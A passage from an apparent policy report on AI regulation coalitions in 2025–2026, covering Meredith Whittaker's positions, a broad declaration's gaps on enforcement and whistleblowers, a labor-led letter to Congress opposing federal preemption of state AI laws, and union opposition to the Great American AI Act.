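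Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and a founder of AI Now, also endorsed the declaration. In 2023 she mocked a one-sentence warning about extinction as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*. Her two positions can be consistent, because the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 warning, while the 2026 declaration would restrict those companies and covers many of the harms she has worked on. AI Now has also talked to the other side of the debate. It announced that its co-director, Amba Kak, would join a Harvard discussion in November 2025 with someone from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

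The declaration is vague about enforcement, and its supporters could easily disagree about it. Steve Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America both endorsed the declaration, but they are unlikely to want the same regulator. The declaration also has no principle on protecting whistleblowers, although this is one of the easiest measures for unions and safety researchers to agree on.

A spring 2026 letter to Congress made proposals closer to ordinary lawmaking. The Economic Policy Institute, We Build Progress, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Workshop led the 40 organizations that sent it, and the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America had also signed by May 7. In the letter, reproduced in Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the signers say they want any federal AI law to make workers' rights and livelihoods a core concern.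 They praise existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labor market data, and ask a new commission of House Democrats to give priority to members who understand labor protections.

Their most specific demand is that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can go further. They object to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which aimed to block state AI laws, and to the administration's later proposal for Congress to limit such laws.

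The letter never mentions superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute could sign it without giving up any of its positions. The institute also had a direct interest in the main demand, because a federal law that overrode state AI rules could cancel a state's protections against catastrophe as well as those for job applicants. Under the proposal in Amodei's November essay, states could likewise add to federal requirements.

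The issue came up again in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a bill that would override state laws. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, said "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry.
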